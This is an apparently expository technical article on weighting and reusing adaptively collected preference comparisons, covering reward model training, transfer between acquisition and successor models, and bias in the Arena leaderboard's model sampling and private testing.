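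Bradley–Terry scores are M-estimators, which are estimates found by maximising or minimising a sum over observations. *Statistical Inference with M-Estimators on Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) divides a probability fixed in advance by the actual selection probability, and weights each observation by the square root of the result. The square root is meant to stabilise the variance, as in Hadad and colleagues' weights, but it means the weights only partly undo the selection. In the three-model example, A–B would still have √8, or about 2.8, times the weight of each other pair, so B would still rank first. These weights suit a reuser who trusts the Bradley–Terry model and wants valid intervals.

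Guo and Xu drop the assumption that the model is correct. They weight each observation by the full inverse of its selection probability, and prove that the estimates follow a normal distribution around the target if every option keeps a minimum selection probability and the probabilities converge to the same values every time the data collection is repeated. In a revised version, Guo and Xu (2026) allow the minimum to shrink over time, as long as it shrinks more slowly than 1/t.

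Setting a minimum selection probability does not guarantee that weighted estimates will follow a bell curve. Guo and Xu ran LinUCB, a rule that picks the option with the most optimistic prediction from a linear model, and kept every option's probability at 1% or higher. The model's predicted rewards were proportional to a feature of the situation, but that feature had no effect on the actual rewards. Across 2,500 runs of 10,000 rounds, the rule settled into one of two patterns, and the weighted estimates did not follow a bell curve, although they did when options were chosen at random. Someone reusing the data has only one run, so probabilities that level off in the log are weak evidence that they would level off at the same values in another run. Rerunning the whole collection process with simulated judgments is a better check.

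### When nobody logged the probabilities

If the publisher kept the code, the candidates and the state of the reward model at each batch, the reuser can **replay the rule** by repeating the selection step many times with the actual history and counting how often it picks the pair in the dataset. In the four-response example, DRTS picked a pair containing B about 3% of the time. Estimating a 3% probability to within a tenth of its value takes about 3,000 draws. The replay has to keep the original judgments, because new ones would give the probabilities for a different history.

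Without the code, the reuser can **estimate the probabilities from counts**, but this works only if the counts separate cases that the rule treated differently. Suppose there are 1,000 responses, half with a true win rate of 80% and half with 20%, and the rule gives a second vote after every win and after a fifth of losses. Then 60% of responses get a second vote. Weighting all the second votes with a probability of 0.6 gives an average win rate of 62%, when the true average is 50%. Counting separately after wins and after losses gives probabilities of 1 and 0.2, which removes the bias.

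Finer categories make the counts less reliable. A pair with a 10% selection probability would usually appear between 2 and 11 times in a batch of 64, so its estimated weight could range from about 6 to 32 when it should be 10. Merging neighbouring batches makes the weights more stable, but assumes that the selection rule barely changed between them.

If neither method is possible, analysts can still report bounds. Suppose we know only from the long-answer dataset's documentation that a medical prompt was 10 to 20 times as likely to be selected as a recipe prompt. The long answer's win rate is 80% if each recipe vote gets 10 times the weight of a medical vote, and 84% if it gets 20 times the weight. That range would be narrow enough for many purposes, and it is well above the unweighted 62%.

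### Why weighting cannot repair a deterministic rule

In the four-response example, DeltaUCB chose A and D with probability one, so every vote in the dataset gets a weight of one and the weighted estimate equals the unweighted one. Replaying the rule gives the same probabilities each time, and estimating them from counts only hides the problem. For deterministic rules like this one, Hadad and colleagues mention a heuristic that uses past selection shares as probabilities, with a lower limit to prevent huge weights, but they warn that the resulting estimates are not guaranteed to follow a bell curve.

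Some deterministic rules have a random step that a reuser can exploit. "Explore-then-commit" designs choose at random for a fixed period and then always pick the leader, so data from the first period can be used alone. Other rules rank a random batch of prompts and keep the top ones. Suppose a rule draws ten prompts from a large pool and keeps the best five. A prompt in the batch that outranks only 30% of the pool is kept if at least five of the other nine rank below it, which happens about 10% of the time. Weighting can work because this probability, calculated before the other nine are drawn, is above zero, although a prompt at the very bottom of the pool still has no chance of being kept.

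For options that a deterministic rule did keep selecting, simulation can replace weighting. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) tests a possible win rate for an option by running the known rule many times on outcomes simulated with that rate, and rejects the rate if the observed average would be unusual. The simulation also needs win rates for the other options. Using their observed averages can give invalid results even for a simple explore-then-commit design, so the method deliberately sets these rates too high. In the paper's experiments, its intervals had the intended coverage and were up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods.

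Simulation does not recover information missing from the data. When Williams and colleagues applied a simpler version of the simulation method to their Thompson sampling data, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%, but the test detected a real ten-point difference only 17% of the time. Hadad and colleagues describe another option, confidence sequences, which are valid for any selection rule and at any stopping time but are often wide.

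None of these methods can estimate the result of a comparison that the rule never made. If the rule in the three-model example had never compared A with C, A's average win rate against the other two could be anywhere from 22.5%, if it always loses to C, to 72.5%, if it always beats C. B's average is 62.5%. Ranking A first would therefore require knowing that it beats C more than 80% of the time, which can be established only with new votes or a statistical model the reuser is willing to trust.

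## Training another reward model on the data

Weights change how much each comparison counts, but not which comparisons are in the dataset. This matters when someone trains a new reward model on the data, which is the most common reuse. The acquisition model is the one whose uncertainty guided the selection, and a successor model is a different model trained later on the same data. The successor may learn little even if every recorded judgment is sound, because the comparisons were chosen to fill gaps in the acquisition model's knowledge.

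### Why one model's questions may not suit another

Suppose the budget allows one more comparison, either between two maths proofs or between two jokes. The acquisition model gives the first proof a 50% chance of winning and the first joke a 95% chance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the proofs and about 0.05 for the jokes, so an information-seeking rule selects the proofs. A successor that is better at maths might give the first proof a 95% chance and the first joke a 55% chance. It would have learned about five times as much from the joke comparison, which was never collected.

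Blind spots are harder to notice. ActiveUltraFeedback measures uncertainty by the spread in scores among small networks that share one language model. If that language model represents real and invented citations in nearly the same way, the networks may all score them alike. The spread is then small, so a rule that selects comparisons by uncertainty rarely picks ones between real and invented citations. A new reward model that could have learned the difference gets few examples of it.

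However, some pairs are hard for every model, and a large dataset may contain enough variety for any successor. Researchers first measured the net effect of these factors with text classifiers rather than reward models.

### Early evidence from text classifiers

The terms "acquisition model" and "successor model" come from Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*. They used three classifiers, a support vector machine based on word counts and two kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. With each classifier, they repeatedly selected the texts whose category it predicted with the least confidence. They then trained all three on each selected dataset and on random samples of the same size, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

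The table averages their results for datasets that contained 20% of the available texts. It gives the gain in accuracy over random data, in percentage points.

| Task | Data selected by the same classifier | Data selected by another classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Subjective or objective statements | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of question | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Sentiment of customer reviews | −0.1 | −1.4 |

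Classifiers did better with data they had selected themselves than with random data in 10 of 12 cases. Data selected by another classifier beat random data in only 10 of 24. The LSTM did worst with another classifier's data, which was less useful to it than random data in seven of eight cases. But when Lowell and colleagues had two other models find names in text, each scored 0.4 to 1.1 points higher with data the other had selected than with random data.

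Transfer looked safer five years later. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) tested three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, in 72 configurations that combined four classification tasks, three selection methods and the six ways of passing data from one model to another. Each configuration ran 20 times, up to 1,500 labels, and its average performance over the whole run was compared with that of random data. The selected data was significantly better in 40 configurations, significantly worse in 17 and indistinguishable in 15. With the first 500 labels left out, it was better in 56 and worse in only 5.

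The selection method made a large difference. Entropy sampling did worse than random data in 11 of its 24 transfers, while BADGE, which selects examples that are both uncertain and different from each other, did worse in 2 of 24. After the first 500 labels, those numbers fell to 3 and 0.

To explain this, Jelenić and colleagues measured how differently two models choose. They compared each batch of 50 texts that the acquisition model picked with the batch that the successor picked when it ran its own selection. They paired texts across the two batches so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible, then averaged those distances over all the batches to get what they call the acquisition sequence mismatch. Transfer worked better when the mismatch was low, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.38 across the four tasks, so the mismatch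 accounted for at most about 14% of the variation in ranks. It depended more on the selection method than on which two models were involved.

A reuser who has the candidate pool and the selection code could adapt this measure to preference data. Jelenić and colleagues could let the successor run its own selection from start to finish because every text already had a label. In a preference dataset, the successor would soon pick pairs that nobody had judged. The reuser can avoid this by following the recorded history. For each batch, they would train the successor on the judgments available at the start and compare the pairs it would pick with those actually picked. A high mismatch would be a reason to test the data more carefully, but the correlations are too weak to justify discarding it.

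### What the ActiveUltraFeedback scores show

Melikidze and colleagues provide much more relevant evidence because they trained actual reward models. For each selection method, they trained a new reward model on the resulting dataset, whose preference labels came from a language model. They tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas. They also trained a chatbot on each dataset by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the chosen responses without training a reward model first. They repeated the chatbot training with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different loss functions.

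The table shows the gain over the untrained starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chatbot columns show the average gain on four benchmarks, which test mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness.

| Method | Reward model | Chatbot, DPO | Chatbot, IPO | Chatbot, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.278 | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.287 | 0.036 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
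| MaxMin | 0.318 | 0.111 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
| InfoMax | 0.297 | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| DTS | 0.224 | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.230 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DRTS | 0.312 | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.339 | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 for the reward models or 0.008 for the chatbots. By that standard, the reward model trained on DeltaUCB's data was significantly better than the one trained on random pairs, and the one trained on double Thompson sampling's data was significantly worse.

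The threshold for reward models is lenient, because a gap of 0.02 between two single runs could easily be chance. Training on one fixed dataset with five different random seeds gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.011, so the difference between two runs would have a standard error of about 0.016. The pair selection and the training of the acquisition model were also rerun five times for each of the two new rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, with the responses and the judge's scores kept fixed. The average gain was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs.

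They do not explain why these averages are so far below the figures in the table. This may be partly because they tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each adaptive rule and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2, while random selection had no settings to tune. The repeats may also have used the settings best for DPO. Still, DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four sets of prompts they tried, by 0.023 to 0.061, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than it looks from the figure of 0.339.

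The results for DeltaQwen are much clearer. Its data produced the best chatbot under DPO but by far the worst reward model, which scored 0.09 to 0.28 lower on RewardBench 2 than random selection for every set of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the data's lack of variety. The preferred response always comes from the larger of two models, so a reward model can fit the data by learning to recognise that model's style, which would not help it judge responses from other sources. Imitating the larger model may still be enough to improve a chatbot.

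InfoMax has the opposite problem. A reward model trained on its data was slightly better than one trained on random pairs, but a chatbot trained on its data was among the worst. When trained with IPO, the chatbot lost almost all its ability to solve school math problems.

DeltaQwen and InfoMax give the best evidence about using data collected for one purpose for another, because each had the same settings for reward models and DPO. DeltaUCB's two figures come from different settings, one tuned for each use, so a single DeltaUCB dataset may not match both.

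Even changing the training method can remove a dataset's advantage. DeltaQwen's data was the best for DPO but did worse than random pairs under IPO and SimPO. DeltaUCB's lead over random selection fell from 0.074 under DPO to 0.003 under IPO and 0.009 under SimPO, which is within the variation between seeds. DTS gained half as much as random selection under DPO but slightly more than random selection under IPO. DRTS was the most consistent, though its lead also shrank.

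The savings also depend on what the data is used to train. For chatbots trained by DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons beat 60,000 random ones, but a reward model needed about 40,000 to match one trained on the full original UltraFeedback dataset. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that variety matters more for reward models than differences in quality do, which would also explain why random pairs did so well.

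### Changes of model and of annotator

ActiveUltraFeedback built its acquisition model on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter model from the Llama family as the successor, so every result for an adaptive rule in the table involves a transfer between model families. This is encouraging for DRTS and DeltaUCB, which mostly depend on which responses the acquisition model scores as good or bad. Those scores may differ less between models than uncertainty estimates do.

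The experiments lack a matched condition, in which the successor is built on the same language model that guided the selection. Without it, we can't tell whether DTS trained a poor reward model because its comparisons suited only the acquisition model or because they suited no model. Adding this condition would take little compute, because the judge's scores already exist. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that the selection loop took 32 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for writing and scoring the responses.

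The results might also differ with human judgments. The judge was set up to always give a response the same score, so even its near-ties have consistent winners. People are less consistent, which would probably make data full of near-ties even less useful. The judge's quirks may also be easier for a reward model to learn than people's varied tastes.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* did use human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Its modified version of the BALD selection rule needed about 33% fewer comparisons than random selection to predict new judgments equally well, while plain BALD did no better than random. The reduction was similar with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. But each model selected its own data, so the study doesn't show how well a different model would learn from that data. Many reusers train a new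 model on human judgments of comparisons that an older model selected, and neither project tests this situation.

### Comparisons from earlier versions of a chatbot

A development team faces a milder version of the problem each time it retrains its chatbot, because the reward model was trained on comparisons between the old chatbot's responses and now has to score the new one's. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes how such a reward model becomes inaccurate as the chatbot changes, and reports better results from continually adapting it to the latest responses.

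The team could therefore discard its old comparisons or keep them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared the options over four rounds. In each round, the latest chatbot answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a large reward model judged the pairs in place of people. They trained a new small reward model on these judgments, trained the chatbot against it, and checked the result with the large model.

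Training on all the comparisons so far worked best. Wolf and colleagues also tried a random sample from all rounds, the same size as the latest batch. It did slightly better than the latest batch alone, but not as well as the full collection. Most of the benefit of keeping old comparisons seems to come from having more data, and their age did little harm. The chatbot had only 410 million parameters and the judgments had no human noise, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. The experiment also involved no selection rule, and only the chatbot that wrote the responses adapted.

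Another option is to keep the old comparisons but weight them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights, which give more weight to a comparison if the current chatbot is more likely than the original one to write the responses in it. Periodically retraining the reward model with these weights clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. The weights depend on the original chatbot's probability for every response, so a reuser can only calculate them if the publisher released that chatbot or recorded the probabilities.

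### Whether to weight the training loss

Those weights correct for who wrote the responses, but correcting for a selection rule requires the inverse selection probabilities from the previous section. Without them, the rule can influence what the model learns. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026), which covers training on example answers rather than comparisons, points out that two rules that select different data from the same pool train a model towards different behaviour.

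Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the correct weights for a rule that never picks the same item twice. Suppose the pool contains N comparisons, the rule will pick M of them in total, and it picks the m-th with probability q. That comparison's loss gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

Just before the m-th choice, N − m + 1 comparisons remain, so (N − m + 1) × q is the ratio of this choice's probability to its probability under uniform random selection. If the rule chooses uniformly at random, this ratio and the weight both equal 1.

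The formula is more complicated than 1/q because the pool shrinks with each judgment. We already know the loss on every comparison judged so far, so the next one we judge only has to represent those that remain. Adding the known losses to the estimate for the rest gives an unbiased estimate of the total loss over the original pool. Each round gives one such estimate, and the formula averages them, giving later ones more weight.

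Suppose the pool has 1,000 comparisons and the budget is 100. The first comparison picked gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under uniform random sampling, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely. With a budget of 900, these weights would be 0.92 and 1.40. They are closer to 1 because only 100 comparisons are left unpicked, so the weights have less to correct for.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the weights on two kinds of model. In a linear regression, the rule had over-sampled unusual points, which pulled the fitted line away from most of the data. Weighting moved the line back and reduced the error on new data. They also trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss and made the estimate less variable, but the network trained with them did slightly worse on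 new digits than one trained without them.

They attribute this to two errors that had been cancelling out. Selecting hard examples makes the average loss look too high. A flexible network partly memorises its training examples, which makes the loss look too low. If only the first error is corrected, the loss still looks too low because of the second. Linear regression has little capacity to memorise, so only the first error affected it.

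Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a type of network that memorises less. If Farquhar and colleagues were right, the weights should have improved this network's predictions, but they made no difference. Murray and colleagues propose that the weights reduce bias but add variance, and that the two effects roughly offset each other. They also argue that the two errors in Farquhar and colleagues' explanation could not have cancelled, because variance always adds to a model's expected error, whatever its bias. The papers disagree about the reason, but neither found that weighting helped a neural network.

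This may not carry over to reward models. A reward model is a very large network, but it is typically trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, with only a few passes over each, so it may memorise less than a network trained on a small set of digits. Once it fits a comparison well, though, the weight has little effect. If the model already gives the recorded winner a 99% chance, the correction to the score difference is 0.01, and a weight of 10 raises it only to 0.1.

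A reward model is also inflexible because it gives each response a single score, however large the network is. In the earlier example of three models, no set of scores could reproduce the three win rates, and the mix of comparisons decided whether A or B came first. Weighting the comparisons could correct for the mix, which a bigger network would not do. Weighting is therefore most likely to help where people's preferences do not fit a single score.

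Recent studies have weighted preference data for other reasons. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how each training pair affects a reward model's reliance on superficial cues, then retrains with weights that reduce that reliance. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights comparisons from mixed sources to suit a target dataset, and reports that this works on human preferences. Both are evidence that weights can change what a reward model learns. But no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested weighting a reward model's training data by the inverse of an adaptive rule's selection probabilities.

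### Three training runs

A reuser can fill that gap for their own dataset by training the successor in three ways:

1. on the selected comparisons, without weights;
2. on the same number of comparisons drawn at random from the candidate pool;
3. on the selected comparisons, with weights.

The random comparisons need new labels from the same kind of annotator. A random subset of the selected data can't replace them, because it has the same skew as the full set. Some datasets begin with a random batch, which the reuser can use instead of collecting new labels. If that batch contains 3,000 comparisons, the other two runs should also use 3,000 each, preferably spread over the whole collection period. Results at that size may understate how well the full dataset would work, since Jelenić and colleagues found fewer failures as the number of labels grew.

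For the weighted run, it helps to scale the weights to average 1. Otherwise they also change the size of the training steps, and the run tests two changes at once. Inverse-probability weights can't be used if the selection rule was deterministic, but the reuser can still weight the data so that each topic or pair of source models has the same share as in the target.

All three reward models should then predict the same new judgments, on comparisons drawn at random from the prompts and responses that the successor will score. A public benchmark is a poor substitute. Melikidze and colleagues found a reward model that scored higher than their judge on RewardBench 2 (0.839 compared with 0.744), but chatbots trained on the reward model's labels were considerably worse than those trained on the judge's.

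Each run needs repeating with several seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.011, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, five repeats per run reduce the standard error of the difference between two runs to about 0.007. The test set also adds error. If exactly one of two reward models is right on 20% of 2,000 test comparisons, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about one percentage point.

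If the unweighted run does best, the reuser can train on the data as it is. If the random run beats it and the weighted run matches the random one, the dataset contains the right comparisons in the wrong proportions, and weighting is worth the loss of precision. If the random run beats both, the selected comparisons probably suited the acquisition model better than the successor, or the weights added too much noise. In either case, the next part of the budget should go to random comparisons. The reuser can add these to the selected data rather than replacing it, since a dataset that does worse than a random one of equal size may still improve a larger mixture.

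## Ranking models from adaptively chosen comparisons

Weights of this kind may be untested on reward models, but Arena, the public leaderboard that ranks language models by visitors' votes, already uses weights to correct for uneven selection. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Its rule for choosing them has changed several times since 2023, and Arena now claims that the weights stop the rule from affecting the scores.

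### The 2024 rule

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, described the site when it had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Their rule selects each pair of models with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink that pair's confidence interval:

√(S/n) − √(S/(n + 1))

Here n is the number of votes on the pair so far, and S is the estimated variance of those votes. For large n, the expression is close to √S/(2n√n), so a pair with four times as many votes as an otherwise similar pair is about one-eighth as likely to come up next.

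A weighted Bradley–Terry fit turned the votes into a ranking, with each vote weighted by one over the probability of selecting its pair. It estimates the scores that would fit best if every pair of models were compared equally often.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule on votes simulated from scores fitted to 213,576 real votes. Random selection needed 6,800 votes to estimate the pairwise win rates to a precision of 0.2, and their rule needed 4,400. The rule helped much less with the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking. It needed 16,400 votes to reach a precision of 0.3, compared with 17,200 for random selection.

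### Extra votes for leading models

The site later moved away from this rule. In late 2025, LMArena (now Arena) made a public model's chance of appearing increase with its score and the width of its confidence interval. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), Arena selects models uniformly by default, with adjustments such as extra votes for new and leading models. The policy gives no figures for these adjustments.

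LMArena also replaced its old, unmaintained scoring code with an open-source package called Arena-Rank. It listed reweighting among the package's recent upgrades, which suggests that the old code did not always apply the weights from the 2024 paper. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the new weights as inversely proportional to how often comparisons appear.

According to the 2026 policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever selection probabilities the site uses. We can test this by first asking what the weights correct when everything else goes well, and then what conditions the data must meet for them to work.

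### What the weights fix

Weights are meant to keep the ranking from being decided by how often each pair is compared. That happened in the A–B–C example, where enough extra votes on one pair put B ahead of A. Sargent and colleagues' simulation of ten models shows how large this problem can be under rules like Arena's.

The rule that concentrated votes on the current top five was one of four policies that Sargent and colleagues tested, each in 1,000 repetitions of 10,000 votes. The prompts came from a set of about 64,000. The reward model that stood in for voters recorded a tie when its two scores were close, which happened in about 27.5% of comparisons, roughly Arena's own rate. Every policy picked a pair at random 10% of the time, and they differed in how they picked the rest:

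- **Greedy** picks any pair from the current top five.
- **Uncertainty** picks pairs in proportion to one over the gap between their scores.
- **Arena 2024** uses Chiang and colleagues' formula.
- **Arena 2025** is a variant of LMArena's later policy. It gives each model in the top 30% a weight of 3 and every other model a weight of 1, and picks pairs in proportion to the product of their two weights.

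The table gives the coverage of the 90% confidence intervals for the worst-covered of the 45 pairs. The last two columns add predictions from a language model judge.

| Policy | Votes, no weights | Votes, weighted | Votes and judge, no weights | Votes and judge, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 40% | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Uncertainty | 50% | 87% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena 2024 | 88% | 88% | 86% | 87% |
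| Arena 2025 | 72% | 88% | 17% | 88% |

A figure of 88% is about as good as this test allows. Even if every interval had exactly 90% coverage, each of the 45 figures would vary by about one percentage point by chance over 1,000 repetitions, and the lowest would usually be around 88%.

The unweighted intervals fail because they are centred on the wrong value. If their width is right, a coverage of 40% means the estimate for that pair is biased by about 1.9 standard errors. More votes would lower the coverage, because they reduce the standard error without reducing the bias. With four times as many votes in the same proportions, the bias would be 3.8 standard errors and the coverage about 2%. For Arena 2025, the coverage would fall from 72% to about 32%.

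The 2024 rule did little harm because each vote on a pair makes another vote on that pair less likely. In the simulation, S is p(1 − p), where p is the pair's estimated win rate, so the rule initially samples close pairs more often. In the long run, though, each pair's number of votes is proportional to S to the power of 0.2. An evenly matched pair would get only 23% more votes than a pair with a 90% win rate, and less than twice as many as a pair with a 99% win rate. This mix is close enough to uniform that weighting hardly changes it. The near-uniformity also explains why the rule saved so few votes when Chiang and colleagues used it to estimate scores.

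The other policies lack this feedback. Under the uncertainty policy, a pair with a score gap of 0.1 gets 20 times as many of the non-random votes as a pair with a gap of 2, no matter how many votes it already has. Under Arena 2025, a pair of leading models would get about 750 of the 10,000 votes, while a pair of models outside the top 30% would get about 100. Weighting these votes so that every pair counts equally would leave about as much information as 7,100 evenly spread votes, a moderate loss that is much smaller than under the greedy policy.

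### Narrower intervals from a judge

Votes alone often don't give leaderboards the precision they need. Sargent and colleagues report that in October 2026, Arena's confidence set for the top model on its mathematics leaderboard ran from rank 1 to rank 29.

Their method, PP-Rank, adds a judge's predictions for prompts on which nobody has voted. For one pair of models, the estimated win rate is

λ × (judge's average prediction on the unvoted prompts) + weighted average of (vote − λ × judge's prediction for that vote)

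where λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose λ is 1 and the judge gives the first model a 60% win rate on the unvoted prompts. On the prompts with votes, the judge predicted 58%, but people preferred the model only 50% of the time. The estimate is 60% + (50% − 58%) = 52%. The second term removes the judge's eight-point error, provided that the weights make the voted prompts representative. To rank many models, PP-Rank applies the same correction to the equation that determines the Bradley–Terry scores.

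The intervals become narrower because the votes are needed only to estimate the judge's error, which varies less than the votes if the judge is good. PP-Rank sets λ to minimise the variance. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the estimate uses almost only the weighted votes.

Under the greedy policy, the judge made the intervals 19% narrower on average, which would otherwise have required about 55% more votes. Under the other three policies, it reduced the squared error by 30% to 34%. Sargent and colleagues also designed a separate policy that concentrated votes on models still in contention for first place. With weighted votes alone, this policy correctly identified the best model and ruled out the other nine in 52% of runs, compared with 38% for random selection. Adding the judge raised the policy's success rate to 74%. The estimated ranking of all ten models was correct in only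 36% of greedy runs with the judge and 29% without.

The table shows that a judge can also make the results much worse when the votes are unweighted, giving intervals that are both narrow and wrong. This is probably because the judge's predictions cover all pairs equally while the correction mostly reflects the pairs that the policy favoured, so the judge's errors no longer cancel.

The gains may be smaller with human voters. The judge in these experiments was an average of ten language models, and the "voter" was a reward model that always gives a response the same score. People are less consistent, and a judge's verdicts may match a reward model's more closely than they match people's.

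### What the weights need from the data

The simulation tests the weights under ideal conditions. Every pair keeps a known, nonzero chance of selection, the ten models never change, and the prompts always come from the same source. A live leaderboard does not meet these conditions, so the phrase "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set" is too strong.

First, weighting can't represent pairs of models that had no chance to meet. Every Arena comparison includes at least one public model, so two unreleased models never face each other, but retirement affects far more pairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena's data from January 2024 to April 2025 and found that the site had cut the selection rates of 205 of its 243 public models to nearly zero, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The remaining 38 models form 703 of the 29,403 possible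 pairs. Some of the other pairs met before one of the models disappeared, but a model that left in early 2024 can't have faced one that arrived in 2025. The fit fills these gaps by assuming the Bradley–Terry model holds, and weighting was supposed to make that assumption less important.

The mix of prompts also changes as models join and leave the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that the English share of Arena's prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025, while the Russian share rose from 1% to about 16% by the end of 2024. They simulated four models that compete first mostly on one task and then mostly on another. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second, so an even mix of tasks would give B a 55% win rate against D. If D is removed halfway through, the record contains mostly B's wins on the first task.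 In the simulation, removing D changed the final ranking, raising B and C and lowering A and D. Reweighting the existing votes cannot fully replace those that D would have received on the second task.

Even without retirements, the weights have to reflect the selection probabilities at the time of each vote, and weights based on a pair's total number of appearances may not. Suppose the site shows models X and Y together 900 times in January, when few prompts involve code, and X wins 40% of the votes. In June it shows them together 100 times, when many prompts involve code, and X wins 60%. If the site had equal traffic in both months, weights based on the monthly selection probabilities would count the months equally and give X a win rate of 50%, while weights based on the pair's total would count every vote equally and give 42%. The score formula in the 2024 paper has a similar weakness because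 it uses one fixed probability per pair, although the paper's estimate of pairwise win rates uses the probability in each round.

The target can also change when models join or leave. In the A–B–C example, equal weights put A first because A does so well against C. If C were removed and the fit used only votes between the remaining models, B would lead, since B beats A 55% of the time. Each ranking is correct for its own set of models. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that removing an influential competitor can reorder many of the others in real leaderboard data.

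The error may still be small in practice. Bakshi and colleagues corrected Arena's scores for one known failure of the Bradley–Terry model, which is that votes between related models are unusually decisive. After the correction, no model moved more than three places. This supports the general order of the leaderboard, but not the claim that the scores would have been the same whatever the selection probabilities.

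### Uneven sampling in The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues' best-known findings are about which companies' models received the votes. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" defines a model's sampling rate on Chatbot Arena as its share of the day's comparisons, and reports the highest daily rate among each provider's models. This was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. If the site had chosen uniformly among 38 active models, each would have appeared in about 5% of comparisons.

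These maxima probably exaggerate the usual differences. They come from about 5,800 comparisons that the researchers scraped between January and March 2025, or about 65 a day if collected evenly. With samples that small, a model with a true rate of 20% could be expected to reach about 32% on its highest day out of 90. But chance could not plausibly take a model from 5% to 34%, so selection was clearly uneven.

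Over the longer period, Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google received 19.2%. Together, 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received an estimated 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. It attributed the large labs' share to their having several of the best models. It also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models, giving 40.9% instead. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, since the two groups of open models in Singh and colleagues' paper add up to 38.6%.

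Weighting can keep the extra votes from changing what the scores estimate, but it can't make the scores equally precise. With a tenth as many votes, a model's confidence interval is about three times as wide. LMArena's leaderboard used to show only the best rank compatible with each model's interval, which favored models with imprecise scores. It now shows the rank of the estimated score along with the best and worst ranks that the intervals allow.

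Weighting also doesn't change which providers receive the prompts. A provider whose models appear more often on Arena sees more of its visitors' prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site. Its win rate against a reference model was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed benchmark judged by a language model, so the result does not establish a similar gain on the live leaderboard. This is a fair objection about the size of the effect, but more votes still give a provider more information about what its models will be tested on.

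### Private tests and selective publication

Singh and colleagues' other main complaint is that providers can choose which results reach the leaderboard. Arena lets a provider test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and release the one that does best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Meta released Llama 4.

Publishing only the best of several scores can inflate a model's score even if the site selects every comparison uniformly at random. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The intervals were about ±20 points, so chance could easily produce this difference, as LMArena pointed out. But a provider that publishes the higher score still benefits. With intervals this wide, the better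 of two identical copies would on average score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

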